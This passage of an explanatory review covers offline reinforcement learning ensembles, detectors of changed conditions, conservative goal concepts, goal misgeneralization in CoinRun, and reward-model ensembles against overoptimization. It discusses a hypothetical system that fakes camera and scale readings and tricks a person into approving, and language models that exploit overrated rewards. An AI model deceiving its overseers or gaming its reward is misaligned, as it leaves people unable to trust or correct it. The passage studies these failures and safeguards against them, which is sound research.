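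An and colleagues tested disagreement more directly. With ten value networks, the gap between the average and the lowest estimate was much larger for random actions than for logged ones throughout training. This is encouraging, but random actions, like far-OOD images, are easy to detect. A trained policy is more likely to choose an action that is close to a logged one and whose value the networks overestimate.

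An and colleagues explain why unseen actions can escape the penalty. Suppose all the networks give a logged action the same value, and all their estimates rise by 2 for each unit of extra steering. With half a unit more steering, every estimate is 1 higher. The estimates are still equal, so taking the lowest one applies no penalty. On one Hopper log, SAC-N needed 500 networks to learn stably, even though adding networks increases the penalty slowly. If the estimates are Gaussian, the lowest of 500 is on average only about twice as far below the mean as the lowest of ten. An and colleagues therefore developed EDAC, which adds a training penalty when the networks' estimates slope in the same direction, and which needed fewer than 50 networks.

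The table gives average scores on 18 logs of simulated walking, running and hopping, and on a small log of people using a robotic hand to turn a pen. An expert scores 100.

| Method | Walking, running and hopping | Pen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.9 | 25.8 |
| SAC with two networks | 16.2 | 4.3 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 35.2 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 9.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 52.1 |

Using disagreement was therefore enough to beat CQL on average, and the resulting policies also strayed further from the logged actions. But SAC-N did worse than imitation on the pen log, and An and colleagues suggest this is partly because that log has only 5,000 entries. The CQL figures come from their own runs. CQL's developers had reported 55.8 on the pen log, which is higher than EDAC's score.

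These results suggest that disagreement among the networks identifies actions far from the logged data fairly well, but nearby actions less well unless training keeps the networks diverse. None of the scores directly measures how often the penalized actions were actually bad.

### Whether unseen actions are still the main bottleneck

Many recent papers still treat unseen actions as a major obstacle in offline reinforcement learning. *SMAC* (2026) describes errors in value estimates as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) says that the mismatch between the learned policy and the logged data remains a problem even with powerful networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents BCQ, BEAR, CQL and IQL as ways to control out-of-distribution actions. These statements describe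 the field and are not new measurements of what limits performance.

*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates learning values from the later step of extracting a policy from them, and explains that methods can guard against unseen actions at either step. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) leaves value learning unchanged and studies only how to improve the policy.

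*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a 2024 study that identified policy extraction as a major bottleneck. The 2026 method trains one network only to imitate the log, uses it to propose actions, and uses a value network to choose among them. This limits how far the policy can stray from the log. The paper's main stated limitation is that the method can only choose actions the imitator proposes, which limits performance when good actions are missing or extremely rare in the log.

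The number of proposals matters too. If the best action makes up 0.1% of the imitator's proposals, 32 proposals include it about 3% of the time and 1,000 include it about 63% of the time. But more proposals also bring back the original problem by giving the value network more chances to overestimate a bad action.

Every method still has to handle unseen actions, but they may no longer be the main limit on the best methods. Once a method keeps its policy close to the logged actions, its results depend more on whether the log contains good behavior and whether the policy can learn it.

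### Detecting changed conditions while a policy runs

A trained policy can also meet unfamiliar conditions in use, such as a faulty sensor or a stuck engine. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. This policy had learned by acting, not from a fixed log. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then ran them on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

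Comparing scores before and after the fault would be misleading, because a score may rise as the craft descends even if nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a normal flight that had the same random seed. One detector, based on chaos theory, measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge. Its AUROC was 90.1% in the before-and-after comparison but only 53.9% at matching steps. It still had an AUROC of 81.2% when the before-and-after comparison was run on normal flights, with step 166 treated as the time of the fault, so it had mostly been detecting how much of the flight had passed.

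The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, or 334 if there was no alarm.

| What the detector measures | AUROC | False-alarm rate when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 steps |
| Statistics of recent steps | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 steps |
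| Density of similar normal data | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 steps |
| Divergence of similar trajectories | 53.9% | 74.2% | 262 steps |

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. It uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its alarm threshold was the highest score among normal steps held out from training. Faulty steps usually scored higher than matching normal ones but often stayed below that threshold.

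A detector can raise an alarm quickly and still be poor at detecting faults. When the fault delayed the spacecraft's observations, the detector based on recent statistics had an AUROC of 53.3%, close to chance, but raised its first alarm after an average of 73 steps. Many of those alarms would probably have occurred without the fault.

Some faults were much easier to detect than others. The best AUROC was 99.9% for sensor noise, but 63.6% for a fault that changed the spacecraft's movement only when its main engine fired. For a fault that affected all movement, the prediction-error detector's AUROC rose from 60.8% at the mildest setting to 92.7% at the most severe.

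Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of their benchmark, because they come from one policy in one simple environment. For five of the nine faults, they altered the recorded observations after the flight, so the policy never had to respond to those faults. The benchmark labels every step after a fault begins as anomalous, even if the policy can still land the spacecraft safely.

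## Whether a novelty score can mark the boundary of a learned goal

Offline reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. When engineers cannot write down exactly what they want, they may instead train a network on examples of it. The result is a goal concept, a learned classifier or reward function that rates how well an outcome matches what the engineers want. It rates even outcomes that are nothing like its examples. A system that searches for the highest-rated outcome may therefore find one that the network overrates, just as a policy trained offline can drift toward unseen actions whose values are overestimated.

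One proposed safeguard lets the system pursue only outcomes that resemble approved examples. A novelty score is an obvious way to measure that resemblance.

### Conservative concepts

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might also accept tiny screwdrivers, and the system might make those because they are cheaper. A rule that accepted only the original 10,000 screwdrivers would be useless, because the system could never copy one exactly. Taylor and colleagues wanted a rule between these extremes and called it a conservative concept.

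Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with numbers in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. Suppose someone approves 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. All of these rules fit:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A conservative concept is one of the middle two. It is simple enough to accept some new numbers but doesn't extend to −1 or a billion and one.

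Yudkowsky's main example is a system that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If engineers rely on rejected examples, they need to think of every danger. A system that has learned to avoid botulinum toxin might still use ricin. With a conservative concept, the engineers would instead train it on approved burritos that happen not to be poisonous, and hope that the rule it learns excludes poisons nobody thought of.

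He applied the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative system would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build it with nanomachines. If an unusual step seemed worthwhile, the system could flag it for a person to check.

In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano suggested instead keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making the object most likely to be one. Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches were equivalent, and gave the example of a system that learns from fresh burritos labeled positive and stale ones labeled negative. Under a simple rule, the object most certain to count as a burrito might be something extremely fresh that is otherwise unlike any of the examples.

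Taylor and colleagues suggested that good anomaly detection could help with conservative concepts, but acknowledged that it was unclear what would count as a reasonable one.

### Three premises and four kinds of outcome

A novelty score can mark the boundary of a goal concept only if three premises hold:

1. **Coverage.** The approved examples include the usual range of good outcomes.
2. **Representation.** Bad outcomes differ from the examples in features that the network represents.
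3. **Response.** The novelty score rises when those features change.

The table shows what happens to four kinds of burrito if the system rejects anything with a high novelty score.

| Outcome | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and good | an ordinary burrito | accepted, if coverage holds |
| Novel and good | a safe burrito with a purple tortilla | probably a false alarm |
| Familiar-looking and bad | an ordinary-looking burrito with botulinum toxin | a miss, unless the network represents the toxin |
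| Novel and bad | a plastic burrito | flagged, if representation and response both hold |

Poor coverage mostly causes false alarms. If every approved burrito contained beans, the detector might flag one with rice. The purple tortilla can cause a false alarm even when all three premises hold.

The poisoned burrito is the hardest case because no score can detect the toxin if the network receives only a photograph. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the boundary to apply to the causes of the system's observations, in this case the burrito itself, rather than to the observations.

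Taylor and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a system is supposed to put a sandwich in a room. It could instead place a printed photograph in front of the camera, put a rock on the scale and trick a person into pressing the approval button. They suggest having the system learn features that help predict later observations, since moving the camera would expose the photograph. But a system that replaced its sensor readings with a simulation could fake those observations too.

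Even a network that represents every relevant feature may have too few training examples to learn which features matter. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. In a photograph of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, only the combination of tank and weather would be new. A detector would have to flag that combination, and even then its score would not show whether the label should depend on the tank or the weather.

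### How rare misses would have to be

A defender of the proposal can accept many false alarms. If the system asks a person about every unusual burrito, the person wastes some time, but the system does no harm as long as it flags nearly all the bad ones.

How close to "all" it must get depends on how many bad outcomes arise. If the detector misses each of $b$ bad outcomes independently with probability $m$, the chance that at least one gets through is

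$$1-(1-m)^b.$$

This chance stays below a small limit $\delta$ only if the miss rate is below about $\delta/b$. The table uses a limit of 1%. For comparison, it includes the 4% miss rate that the COVID-19 detector achieved on two public datasets.

| Bad outcomes that arise | Chance that one gets through at a 4% miss rate | Miss rate needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.01% |
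| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.001% |

Taylor and colleagues set a similarly strict standard. They have in mind guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and they consider 95% reliability insufficient.

Such low miss rates can require many false alarms. Suppose the scores of good and bad outcomes follow Gaussians with equal variance. A detector with an AUROC of 95% would have to flag 78% of good outcomes to miss only 0.1% of bad ones. With an AUROC of 99%, it would still have to flag 42%. If a system proposed 10,000 outcomes a year, the 42% rate would mean about 17 checks every working day. This might be acceptable for a few important decisions, if the person checking them can recognize a bad outcome.

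The miss rate would also be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, engineers would need to test about 3,000 independent bad outcomes without a miss. Those outcomes would have to be representative of the ones that will arise later, and nobody has collected such a sample. The calculation also assumes that outcomes don't depend on the detector, but a system that optimizes against the detector may find the bad outcomes it misses.

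### CoinRun and the moved coin

The clearest experiments on a learned goal that stops matching the intended one use CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

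The share of coins an agent collects can hide the problem, because the coin is often in the agent's path anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In the proposal's terms, a coin at the far right is familiar and good, a coin in the middle is novel and good, and reaching the end without a coin is novel and bad. A conservative agent would be unsure about both novel situations and ask for help, which would prevent the mistake.

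Langosco and colleagues tested how the variety of training levels affects the goal an agent learns. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also pursued coins elsewhere. Training needed more variety in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

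These remedies are cheap, but they require knowing which feature to vary. Conservative concepts are meant for cases where engineers don't know.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. This is some evidence against the representation premise, but it isn't conclusive, because the critic's inner layers could represent a feature that doesn't affect its output.

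### Whether agents ask for help at the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a novelty score detects that the coin has moved. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and an expert agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever the novelty score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the next action.

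Five of the scores, including the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the entropy, came from the agent's action probabilities or logits. Two others used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores each new input by its distance from that point. One took the screen image as input, and the other took the agent's feature vector.

With any of the scores, the agent collected more coins than it did without help. However, the action-based scores rarely triggered a request for help when the agent encountered the coin. Most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. During training, the level had always ended there, so standing at the wall with nothing happening was new. A warning at that point can still be useful in CoinRun, but it would come too late if the mistake were irreversible.

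Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using scores from the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would trigger a request on 20% of steps in those levels. On the levels with moved coins, each threshold triggered requests at almost exactly the same rate. Moving the coin therefore seems to have barely changed the overall distribution of scores.

An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly did better than one using the action-based scores and about as well as one using Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they came throughout the level, so the expert could guide the agent before it passed the coin. Deep SVDD on the feature vector also spread its requests out, but the team found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

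To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins to learn when to hand control to the expert. Such training would be impossible in ordinary use, but it shows what information each input contains.

| Helper's input | Requests when the coin is present | Requests when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's feature vector | 6.1% | 13.4% |

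The helper that used the screen image responded to the coin. The one that used the feature vector asked for help mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. Both collected far more coins than any other method.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, which would mean the representation premise fails. The result supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, since the second helper might have found ledges easier to learn from even if the features contained some information about the coin. Training an oracle classifier on the agent's features to predict whether a coin is visible would test this more directly.

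The screen image provides a separate test of the response premise. The image clearly shows the coin, and the first helper learned to use it, but Deep SVDD did only slightly better with the image than the action-based scores. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters. So better features alone would not be enough if the detector gave more weight to changes in the scenery than to the coin.

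### Asking for help in other environments

One game with one kind of shift is a narrow test. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. Each request carried a penalty, and they averaged results over a range of penalties.

Danesh and colleagues' agents also had to choose a threshold without access to the expert or the test environment, so the researchers simulated the test with training tasks. A deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the agent needing help, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best result came from a method that chose its settings this way.

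No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, but the comparison may be unfair because Deep SVDD used default settings. In the paper's appendix, the agent asks for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which is the reverse of the rule in the main text. If the code followed the appendix, the agent would have asked for help in the most familiar situations.

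Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers directly on the test environments, which did substantially better in ten of the 19. In 15 environments, helpers that received raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. Like the CoinRun result, this suggests that an agent's internal features often leave out information about when it needs help.

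These experiments mostly test the response premise, and they do so on failures of skill. In Danesh and colleagues' version of CoinRun, for example, the test levels were harder, but the coin stayed in the same place. An agent may be uncertain when it cannot make a difficult jump, but it can run past the coin confidently if it has learned the wrong goal. So good results on harder levels would not show that a score can detect a misgeneralized goal.

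### Novelty scores for reward models

Language models are a more practical example of a learned goal. Developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, so the reward model acts as its goal concept.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score to this setting. For two responses to the same prompt with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the score is

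$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}\big).$$

They used a reward model trained on English summaries. To create a distribution shift, they translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is how often the reward model ranked the preferred summary higher.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | AUROC for detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | n/a |
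| Translated | English | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 77.1% |

The score responded more strongly to shifts that reduced accuracy more, which is encouraging, but even the highest AUROC, 77.1%, is far below what a low miss rate would require. In a separate test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries. When they changed some of the words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident on near-OOD responses. When they changed most of the words, its confidence fell too.

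These tests check the response premise for changes in language and wording, not for bad outcomes. A good summary in French is novel, but flagging it would be a false alarm if the reward model still judged it correctly.

The energy score also has a flaw that matters more for a goal concept than for detecting translations, which is that it falls as either reward rises. A pair with rewards of 2 and 1 has an energy of −2.3. If the reward model overrates a bad response and gives it 8 instead of 2, the energy falls to −8.0. Overrated responses therefore make a pair look more familiar, and these are the responses that a language model is most likely to exploit. The overall level of the energy is also partly arbitrary, as it is with an ordinary classifier.

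### Disagreement between reward models

Engineers can also train an ensemble of reward models and penalize disagreement, as in offline reinforcement learning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether this reduces overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. To avoid the expense of human judges, they measured quality with a much larger "gold" reward model, which they also used to label the training pairs for the smaller models.

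With $k$ reward models, they compared three ways to combine the rewards: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The example below uses five models and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | True reward | Rewards from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
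| Bad, one model fooled | 1.5 | 6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Bad, all models fooled | 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average is higher for the response that one model overrated than for the good response. The other two methods avoid this mistake, but all three give the highest score to the response that every model overrated.

Coste and colleagues first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Using the ensemble's lowest reward or penalizing disagreement did not lead to overoptimization, but averaging the rewards did when they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the training pairs. With those labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

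Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest reward or penalizing disagreement reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

This is better evidence for the response premise than the translation tests, because the responses came from a system that was searching for high rewards. But the five models shared a pretrained starting point, training data and settings, and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The wrong labels were also random. If human judges consistently preferred responses that sounded confident, every model could learn the same mistake, and their agreement would make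 a confident but false answer look safe.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shared even more between the models by replacing three separate reward models with one network that had three final layers. It reached similar gold scores, so training separate networks added little in that test. But if the shared features omit something that makes a response bad, none of the final layers can detect it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still describes taking the lowest reward and penalizing disagreement as the more effective ways to combine an ensemble.

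Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained from different random seeds consistently pursued the wrong goal. An ensemble of those agents would probably agree on running to the end of the level, so a disagreement penalty would give little warning that the coin had moved.
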